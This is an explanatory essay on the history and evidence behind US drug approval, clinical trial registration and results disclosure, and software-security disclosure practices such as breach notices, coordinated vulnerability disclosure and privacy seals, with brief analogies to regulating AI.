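The first federal drug law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, was largely a disclosure rule. It banned false labels and adulterated products, and required labels to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium and alcohol. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history written for the agency, reports that the listing requirement alone led many manufacturers to stop using dangerous ingredients.

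But companies did not have to show anyone evidence before they sold a drug, and the government had to prove that a label was false. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not about what it could cure. Congress banned false claims of a cure the following year, but only where the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s some diabetics were taking Banbar, a remedy made from milk sugar and horsetail weed, instead of insulin. Its seller defended himself in court with letters from grateful customers. Officials produced death certificates showing that some of the same customers had died of diabetes, but he won because the government could not prove that he knew Banbar was useless.

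In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, without testing it on animals or people. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) reports that the product killed 107 people, many of them children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the product contained exactly what the company said it did. Massengill had broken the law only by calling it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had used a more accurate name, the FDA would have had no legal power to seize the product.

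The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 therefore made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling.

### What the safety review missed

The 1938 Act did not require companies to show that a drug worked, and the evidence they sent was often very poor. The FDA's former chief counsel, William Goodrich, recalled that companies gave samples to doctors and collected letters in return. A typical reply was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." A former medical director of the drug company Squibb complained at Senate hearings led by Estes Kefauver that firms "market so many of their failures".

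The Act also left drug trials almost unregulated. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had doubts about the drug and never approved it, so the existing law kept it off the American market. But the company had already sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. According to Junod, more than a dozen American babies were affected.

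In 1962 Congress amended the law to deal with both problems. Companies had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, from adequate and well-controlled studies. They could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline. Patients in trials had to give informed consent, and companies had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people. The thalidomide disaster got the amendments passed, but it had little to do with proof of effectiveness, which was Kefauver's cause.

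Davies and Smakman (2024) found in *New rules?* that the UK's systems for regulating medicines, finance and carbon emissions also developed over time in response to growing harm.

### From the first dose to the pharmacy

A new drug now goes through the following steps in the United States:

1. The company studies the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It does not need the FDA's permission for this.
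2. It files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. A separate ethics board must also approve the plan.
3. The FDA has 30 days to review the application. If it does not object, the trial can begin.
4. Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to between 20 and 80 people, mainly to study its safety at different doses. Phase 2 tests whether it works in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand, and should show whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
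5. The company applies to sell the drug. The FDA can refuse, ask for more evidence, or approve the drug for particular uses. It also approves the label, and the company may promote the drug only for the approved uses.
6. After sales begin, the company must report side effects and may have to run more trials. The FDA can add warnings or withdraw its approval.

The FDA can block or halt a trial by issuing an order called a clinical hold. It may do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk, or if the investigators are unqualified. In phases 2 and 3, it can also issue a hold if the trial's design is too poor to answer the question. During a hold on a running trial, the company cannot enroll anyone else, and patients already in the trial normally stop taking the drug unless the FDA decides they would be safer continuing.

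In July 2025 the FDA put a hold on several of Sarepta Therapeutics' gene-therapy trials, after three patients who had received the company's treatments died. On the same day it asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a related treatment already on sale. The trials had to stop at once, but Sarepta refused to stop shipping Elevidys, then agreed three days later.

The FDA controls new drugs at two main checkpoints, before trials and before sale. A trial may go ahead if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but a company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The law is therefore more permissive about research than about sales.

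### The drugs already on the market

The 1962 amendments also required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 actually worked. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up thirty expert panels to examine more than 3,400 products. By 1984 the FDA had classified 2,225 of them as effective and 1,051 as ineffective, with 167 still undecided. So nearly a third of the products had passed a safety review and reached patients without good evidence that they worked. Some of these may still have helped people, because a drug failed if its maker lacked adequate evidence.

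Manufacturers fought to keep their products on the market. Upjohn went to court over Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, and the FDA faced a separate hearing for every drug it wanted to remove. In 1970 the FDA issued rules defining an adequate study and denied a hearing to any company without one. The courts upheld this approach, and by the end of 1971 no company had produced enough evidence to get a hearing.

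The review has still not finished. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on 27 May 2026 about pills that combine oestrogen with an androgen. It also lists five open cases, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs involved can stay on sale until the FDA decides. A company has good reason to supply good evidence quickly when it wants to sell a new drug, but it may gain more from delay once the drug is on the market.

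### How many useful drugs did the law prevent?

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient in 1951–62, but only 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the 1962 amendments for the whole fall. He used data from 1948–62 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. From these relationships, he projected that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments.

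Peltzman concluded that the law had kept out good and bad drugs alike, and that it cost patients the equivalent of a 5–10 per cent tax on medicines. He used the American Medical Association's reviews to count drugs that seemed ineffective or poor value. He found 16 among 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 among 94 from 1964–70, a difference he thought could be due to chance.

Peltzman's count covered only drugs with new active ingredients. Before 1962, companies introduced about seven times as many other products each year, mostly combinations of existing drugs. He acknowledged that the Association was especially critical of these, so his sample left out the products where the law probably prevented most waste. This may explain why he found so much less waste than the FDA's review of older drugs did. He also left the law's effects on drug safety to a separate study.

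Five years later, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman had attributed to the law everything his model could not explain. Scientists might already have made the easiest discoveries, and thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without new rules. Safety testing was also becoming more sophisticated and expensive.

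To separate these explanations, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They counted how many new drugs each country's companies discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this measure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The British fall suggests that much of the American decline would have happened anyway. But the American decline was twice as steep, and they estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3. That accounts for more than a third of the total rise in costs.

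This estimate is more credible than Peltzman's, though it relies on only two years of British data from before the change. It may be too low, because Grabowski and colleagues treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. British companies also wanted to sell in America, so the American law could have raised their costs too. The estimate leaves out the law's benefits, so it cannot show whether the law was worth having.

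The people harmed by slow approval are hard to identify, because few families know that a drug that arrived two years late could have saved someone. Doctors may notice the injuries when a bad drug reaches patients, and the FDA gets the blame. *Peltzman Revisited* finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020. That supports a faster process but not a weaker requirement for proof, since the main vaccines had already gone through placebo-controlled trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

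### Did deadlines make approvals less safe?

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug reviews by charging companies fees to pay for more FDA staff. In return, the FDA accepted targets for review times. Meadows reports that the fees allowed a 60 per cent increase in staff reviewing new drugs, and that by 2002 the target for a new drug was ten months.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched in the last two months before a review deadline. Drugs approved in those two months were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning.

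FDA staff disputed the data, and safety withdrawals are so rare that a few errors could change the result considerably. A larger analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Reviewers under pressure may have overlooked risks, or they may have left the most doubtful drugs until last, in which case some would have caused problems no matter when the FDA approved them. Either way, a regulator needs enough time and staff to use its power to refuse approval.

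### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has also had a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company promises to run a further, confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

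Companies have often been slow to keep this promise. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that nearly half of the uses the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Some of those approvals were recent, so not all the missing trials were late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their trials.

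Completed trials often had disappointing results. *The therapeutic futility paradox* cites a study of 46 uses of cancer drugs, followed for more than five years, of which only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit. By 31 August 2025, 31 cancer uses had lost their accelerated approval. For 23 of these, the original evidence came from trials without a control group. Those uses stayed approved for an average of five years, and one use lasted ten years.

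Even a successful confirmatory trial may not show that patients live longer or feel better. According to research that Naci and colleagues cite, more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate endpoint again at the confirmatory stage.

Naci and colleagues also estimated what patients gained from getting cancer drugs early. They studied 90 uses that the FDA approved through this route from 2012 to 2020, and about 179,000 Medicare patients who received the drugs before the FDA had confirmed or withdrawn those uses. About 17 per cent of the patients took a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Another 45 per cent took one that lengthened life in trials, and this group gained roughly 76,000 years of life, or just under a year each. Three approvals produced over two-thirds of this gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of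 life gained.

These figures come from a model. Medicare does not publish how many people take a drug for each of its uses, so the researchers estimated those numbers from one large insurer's records. They counted only survival as a benefit, though a drug that does not lengthen life may still relieve symptoms. Accelerated approval seems to have helped a large minority of these patients substantially, while many others took expensive drugs that did not extend their lives.

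The FDA also found it hard to remove a drug that failed. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, which was supposed to prevent premature birth. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022, during that dispute, Congress gave the FDA more power. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and can set targets for enrolling patients and finishing the trial. Companies must report their progress every six months, and they break the law if they fail to pursue the trial diligently. Congress also simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug.

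Some evidence supports starting confirmatory trials earlier. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished these trials sooner when they had begun them before accelerated approval. This is only an association, since companies may start early when they already have a promising drug. But recruiting patients for a trial is much easier before they can get the drug from any doctor.

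### What made approval workable

The FDA approves a drug for a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, so it has a specific claim to test. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable single use. Defining the use matters because the same kind of evidence can be far more reliable for one use than another. Naci and colleagues estimated that Medicare paid about $26,000 for each year of life gained from accelerated approvals for melanoma, but $4.5 million for breast cancer.

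Approval also depends on an endpoint that researchers can measure and that patients care about. Deaths and heart attacks are both, but a trial may take years to record enough of them. Accelerated approval saves time by using a quicker measurement that is less closely connected to patients' health, so it needs the second trial.

Researchers also need a control group to show what would have happened without the drug. Shortly after the Second World War, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues tested the antibiotic streptomycin on tuberculosis patients in Britain. They did not have enough of the drug for everyone, so they chose at random who would get it. This prevented doctors from giving the drug to their healthiest patients and making it look better than it was. American researchers had plenty of streptomycin and treated their patients more effectively, but Junod reports that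 their results were less conclusive.

Finally, the regulator must be able to refuse permission to sell a drug. From 1905 to 1955 the American Medical Association ran a voluntary scheme in which companies paid a fee to have their drugs evaluated for a seal of approval. Its reviewers wanted evidence from clinical trials, but they could not pay for trials or require companies to run them. A company that failed to get the seal could not advertise in the Association's journal, but it could still sell the drug.

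## Did publishing trial results and side-effect reports expose bad drugs?

Before the FDA approves a drug, the company must give the agency the results of every phase 2 and phase 3 trial, including the failures. A doctor who looks the drug up in medical journals may find only the successes, because trials with good results are published more often than others. This publication bias can make a drug look better than it is, even if every published paper is accurate.

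Making companies publish all their results is supposed to fix this. For that to work, the results have to become public, they have to be complete, and someone has to act on them.

### What the journals left out

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about those trials. A follow-up with the same title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) did the same for 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

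| FDA's view of the trials | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as a success despite the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Judged by the journals alone, 94 per cent of the older trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA counted 51 per cent. The 2008 study could not establish whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished results or journals had rejected them.

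Even with the unpublished trials included, the older antidepressants beat a placebo. Their advantage on depression scales was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's full data, compared with 0.41 in the journals, so publication bias made a modest benefit look about a third larger. The exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 per cent for individual drugs, so a doctor could not correct for it by discounting them all equally. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) was published, while 67 per cent of the bupropion trials were not.

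Journals reported the newer drugs more accurately, but the improvement was uneven. They published all the trials of the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, in line with the FDA's view. Vilazodone had two successful trials and five failures, but journals published only the successes. For the four newer drugs together, the benefit was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. This gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but that test favours the doses that did well.

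Two failed trials of another newer drug, desvenlafaxine, show how a company can publish results and still mislead. A single paper combined the trials and changed the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant and appeared in the abstract, but the two separate failures were reported five pages into the results.

### How registration works

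Researchers register a trial by recording its design and primary outcome in a public database, ideally before it starts. The primary outcome is the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. If the results never appear, outsiders can see that the trial took place and ask what happened. Registration also makes it harder to switch to a more flattering outcome later. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of looking helpful on any one measure, researchers who try ten independent measures have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent success.

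A 1997 US law created the main register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Few sponsors used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that trials would have to be registered in advance to be eligible for publication, and in 2005 registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months. But according to Turner and colleagues (2022), journals that claim to follow this policy have continued to publish many trials that were registered late or not at all.

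The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required many trials to be registered and their results posted. According to Gottfried (2026), in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, results are due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, roughly when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. They must include how many people took part and dropped out, the planned outcomes, and any adverse events, meaning medical problems that arose during the trial. The duty applies even if the FDA never approves the product.

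The law has large gaps. It exempts phase 1 trials, and most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside its requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. It also took effect slowly. The detailed rules came into force in January 2017, and a federal court did not extend the reporting duty to trials from the decade before those rules until February 2020.

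### Did registration make treatments look less effective?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

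The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

However, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when the register opened, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. Registration may have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped the trials' original designs.

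Routine treatment of heart disease also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute became more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little sign that the later trials were a harder test for drugs, since 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo. They conclude that their study cannot show that registration caused the fall.

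Changes in what the trials measured explain little of the fall in the share that found a benefit. About half the earlier trials on their list measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and other serious events. But even among the trials that counted serious events, about half of the earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

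Large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that the treatment was significantly better on the main outcome in only 33 of 120 very large trials. Still, 2 out of 25 is a much lower rate. Registration probably explains some of the difference, but these trials cannot show how much.

### How many results are still missing?

On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to be missing results or had not passed ClinicalTrials.gov's quality checks. By the FDA's count, 29.6 per cent of the trials that probably had to post results had not done so (BioSpace, *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). The FDA did not say which years it had examined or how many of the trials concerned drugs rather than medical devices (King & Spalding, *FDA reminds sponsors and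 researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*), so the figure is a poor guide to whether compliance is improving.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, say that in their experience as lawyers, results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Missing results leave anyone using the register with less evidence, and that evidence is also biased if the results were withheld because they were unfavourable.

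Universities also report late, which gives the lawyers' explanation some support. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64 per cent of them in advance and posted results on the register for 46 per cent. Within five years, 81 per cent had reported results somewhere, usually in a journal. Many university trials are not legally required to report results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials with overdue results in October 2020 but counted only four as covered by the US law. That count did not yet account for the court's ruling on older trials.

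### What happens to sponsors that do not report?

The FDA has to notify a sponsor twice before it can fine them. It first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor does not, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act. After that, the FDA can seek a fine and, in serious cases, an injunction or criminal prosecution.

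The FDA rarely goes beyond the first step, a preliminary notice. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the table in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov – Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* showed no fine for any of those eight. The FDA sent two more formal notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

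By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines under the law. That total comes from a public website that lists overdue trials and their sponsors. Staff at the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, which runs the site, set it up because the FDA was not tracking compliance publicly.

Outside pressure has made the FDA more open about offenders but no more willing to fine them. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the agency to publish its preliminary notices and impose penalties. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA began publishing the notices but refused to commit to penalties, citing its discretion.

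A sponsor can therefore ignore the deadline with little fear of a fine. The lack of fines matters more for a company whose drug would sell less well if doctors saw the results than for a sponsor that forgot, which may need only a reminder.

### Finding harm after a drug is on sale

Withholding trial results can also hide a drug's dangers. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Published papers can leave out harms too. Turner's group had earlier found that papers on the older antidepressants often described serious adverse events incompletely or in ways that did not match the FDA's records.

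Even complete trial results will miss some side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore need to keep collecting evidence once many more people are taking the drug.

One way to find harmful drugs is spontaneous reporting, in which a doctor, patient or company reports a possible side effect. This works best for an unusual illness that appears soon after the first dose, and badly for a common illness, because people have little reason to suspect the drug.

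Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and it raises their risk of a heart attack from 10 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. The drug causes 5,000 heart attacks, but another 10,000 would have happened anyway. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would expect 1.5 heart attacks instead of 1, a difference too small to notice, so most of the cases would go unreported.

The regulator could not learn much from counting the reports it received. It would get 150 reports if doctors reported 1 per cent of the 15,000 heart attacks, but also if they reported 1.5 per cent of the 10,000 that would have happened anyway with a harmless drug. Without knowing what share of cases doctors reported, it could not tell the two drugs apart. Incident reports about AI systems are equally hard to interpret if nobody knows how many people use the system or how many failures go unreported.

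In active monitoring, researchers don't wait for someone to suspect a drug. They search the health records of everyone who took it and compare them with similar people who did not. In the same example, 100,000 users would have about 1,500 heart attacks and 100,000 non-users about 1,000, a difference much too large to be chance. The comparison could still mislead if the users were less healthy to begin with, which is why randomized trials remain better evidence when they are large enough.

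Sim and Detmer write that the painkiller Vioxx left the market because it increased the risk of heart disease, and that critics accused its maker, Merck, of withholding results that showed this. If the critics were right, an outside researcher with the trial results could have warned of the risk sooner than a doctor who saw an occasional heart attack among her patients.

Companies seem to finish most of the studies that the FDA asks for after approving a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research from July 2026 which found that they had done so for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned, and had published the great majority of the results. This record is much better than the one for confirming accelerated approvals, though the two figures measure different things.

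### Did anyone act on the results?

Some of the clearest warnings came from publicly funded trials. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs against irregular heartbeats, reported in 1991 that the drugs increased deaths. That was nine years before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so a well-run trial could expose a dangerous treatment without a register.

In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported that hormone treatment with oestrogen and progestin increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic model in which the trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent on it. In the model, the trial prevented illness, which could only have happened if doctors and patients changed what they did after reading the results. But the return is a modelled estimate, and the trial attracted far more attention than most results on the register.

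Investors have also used newly published information about drugs. In July 2025 the FDA began publishing its letters refusing to approve drugs, starting with more than 200. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that companies could no longer easily misrepresent why the FDA had turned them down, because the letter would contradict them. Other analysts said companies had become more forthcoming in their own announcements. Unlike the register, this disclosure does not depend on the company, because the FDA already has the letters and can publish them itself.

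## What did disclosure and certification do for software security?

Companies can sell most software without a regulator's approval, with exceptions such as programs that run aircraft or medical devices. Unlike a drug, which stays the same after its trials, a phone app may change every fortnight, so testing one version may reveal little about the next. Updates also let developers repair products already in use, and the law has done little to discourage them from selling first and fixing flaws later. Software licences usually offer the product "as is" and disclaim liability, so customers tend to bear the losses from security flaws. Much of the pressure on developers to improve security has therefore come from publicity about their failures and from certificates that customers ask to see.

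### Did breach notices reduce identity theft?

A data breach is the loss or theft of personal information that an organisation holds, such as names and credit card numbers. California's law requiring organisations to notify the people affected took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all fifty US states had such a law. Someone who gets a notice can close an account or block new loans in their name. The cost of sending notices and the embarrassment of a breach becoming known should encourage organisations to protect their data better.

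States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison using consumers' reports of identity theft to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average. The estimate in a working version of the paper was 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent.

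The result is fairly fragile. When Romanosky and colleagues measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the total, the fall was about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. Their 2008 draft had found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. But the comparison could also understate the effect. A company has to follow the law of every state where its affected customers live, and if those laws led it to improve its security, people in states without one would have benefited too.

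The estimated 6.1 per cent fall in reported identity theft implies a larger proportional fall in the thefts that breaches caused. The reports covered identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets, and the paper's abstract attributes at most 35 per cent of known cases to breaches. If the laws reduced only thefts caused by breaches, they prevented at least a sixth of them. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with how few people acted on the notices. After a breach at ChoicePoint, a data broker, fewer than 10 per cent of 163,000 consumers took up free credit monitoring.

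Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024) examined the laws' provisions separately. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had previously followed a similar path.

| What the law requires or allows | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notice to the people affected | 3–5% fall |
| Lawsuits by the people affected | 3–5% fall |
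| Notice to a state regulator | about 10% fall |
| Notice even if the stolen data was encrypted | about 10% fall |
| Notice even if the company judges the risk to be low | about 5% rise |

The last result may mean that people who receive too many harmless warnings start to ignore the serious ones. But a warning might also lead people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, so reports could rise even if theft did not. This problem affects every study that relies on consumers' reports. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for it by counting newspaper articles about identity theft, and their result held.

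Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, was more pessimistic. He and a colleague found that breaches became neither fewer nor smaller after states passed the laws, and that misuse of the stolen data showed no lasting fall. The finding on misuse is harder to dismiss than the count of breaches, which is weak evidence because the laws bring more breaches to light and could hide a real decline.

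Ordinary notices therefore helped a little at best. Telling a regulator as well seems to have helped more, perhaps because a regulator can investigate the company and recover money for its customers.

### Which attacks do companies keep quiet?

Companies may conceal a cyber-attack in the hope that nobody finds out. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies announced with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month a company announced an attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month outsiders exposed a withheld one. Amir and colleagues infer that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones.

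The larger fall may partly be a punishment for the concealment itself. The study also cannot include withheld attacks that nobody discovered, and these may have been less serious. It is good evidence that companies under-report attacks, but it cannot show by how much.

Insiders can also profit when a company keeps an attack secret. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade on what they knew when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when they could decide whether to report it. At Equifax, a credit agency that lost data on about 147 million people in 2017, one executive worked out what had happened, sold his shares before the public announcement and later went to prison for it.

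In July 2023 the SEC adopted a stricter rule that requires a listed company to announce a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A company can still gain time by putting off that decision, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay. Some early filers reported incidents that they had not found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to file such reports under a different heading, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

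The rule also gave criminals a new way to threaten their victims. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the gang's attack on it.

In 2025 banking groups petitioned the SEC to rescind the four-day requirement. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) include responses from manufacturers and consumer groups. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that weaker rules or enforcement might lead some companies to spend less on security. The SEC has since begun what appears to be a line-by-line review of its main rules on non-financial disclosure, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). Those rules separately require companies to describe their cyber risk management in the annual report.

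### Publishing flaws to get them fixed

Breach notices come after the damage, but publishing a flaw can prevent damage if the software's developer, or vendor, fixes it before criminals exploit it. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the vendor has a fixed period to release a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. The finder publishes the flaw when the patch is ready or the deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes such reports to vendors, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90.

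The person who finds a flaw has no legal power over the vendor, so the pressure to fix it comes from the threat to publish. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, suppose a vendor has a 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any day while a flaw is secret, and a 5 per cent chance once it is public. After 30 days, about 55 per cent of the secret flaws would still lack a patch, compared with 21 per cent of the public ones.

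Vendors don't treat all flaws alike, which makes patch times hard to compare. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted Arora and colleagues' data for 2001–2003 and questioned the common belief that public disclosure speeds up patches. A simple plot could mislead if people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. Arora and colleagues' statistical model accounted for severity, which makes its estimate more persuasive, but flaws were not made public at random, so other differences between them could still have affected the result.

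Publication also informs attackers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) therefore set out to study attackers and vendors together in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*. Even a patch reveals that there was a flaw to fix. In 2006, Arora and two co-authors reported data from decoy computers showing that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined.

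The danger is greater if someone releases a working attack before the patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. The analysis found that early release of attack code gave criminals a critical head start and created no sense of urgency among companies to fix the flaws. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues, because a vendor can respond to a published flaw even if no one publishes attack code.

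A patch protects only the users who install it. Disclosure of a flaw in a widely used program led its developers to release a patch in March 2017, but Equifax failed to install it on one of its systems. Attackers broke in through the flaw about two months later.

Giving vendors a private deadline before publishing a flaw can preserve most of their incentive to fix it while exposing fewer users. Google's Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it disclosed to them in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw in 2021 was still unfixed after its deadline and the extra time Project Zero sometimes allows. These were mostly large vendors with capable security teams, and they knew Google would publish. A small company that has lost interest in an old product may miss the deadline, and its customers then learn of a flaw they cannot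 fix.

### Why did privacy seals attract worse websites?

Customers can rarely judge a product's security themselves, so companies show them certificates. In the 2000s, websites could display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's list with data on more than 500,000 popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and spyware. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman reports that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

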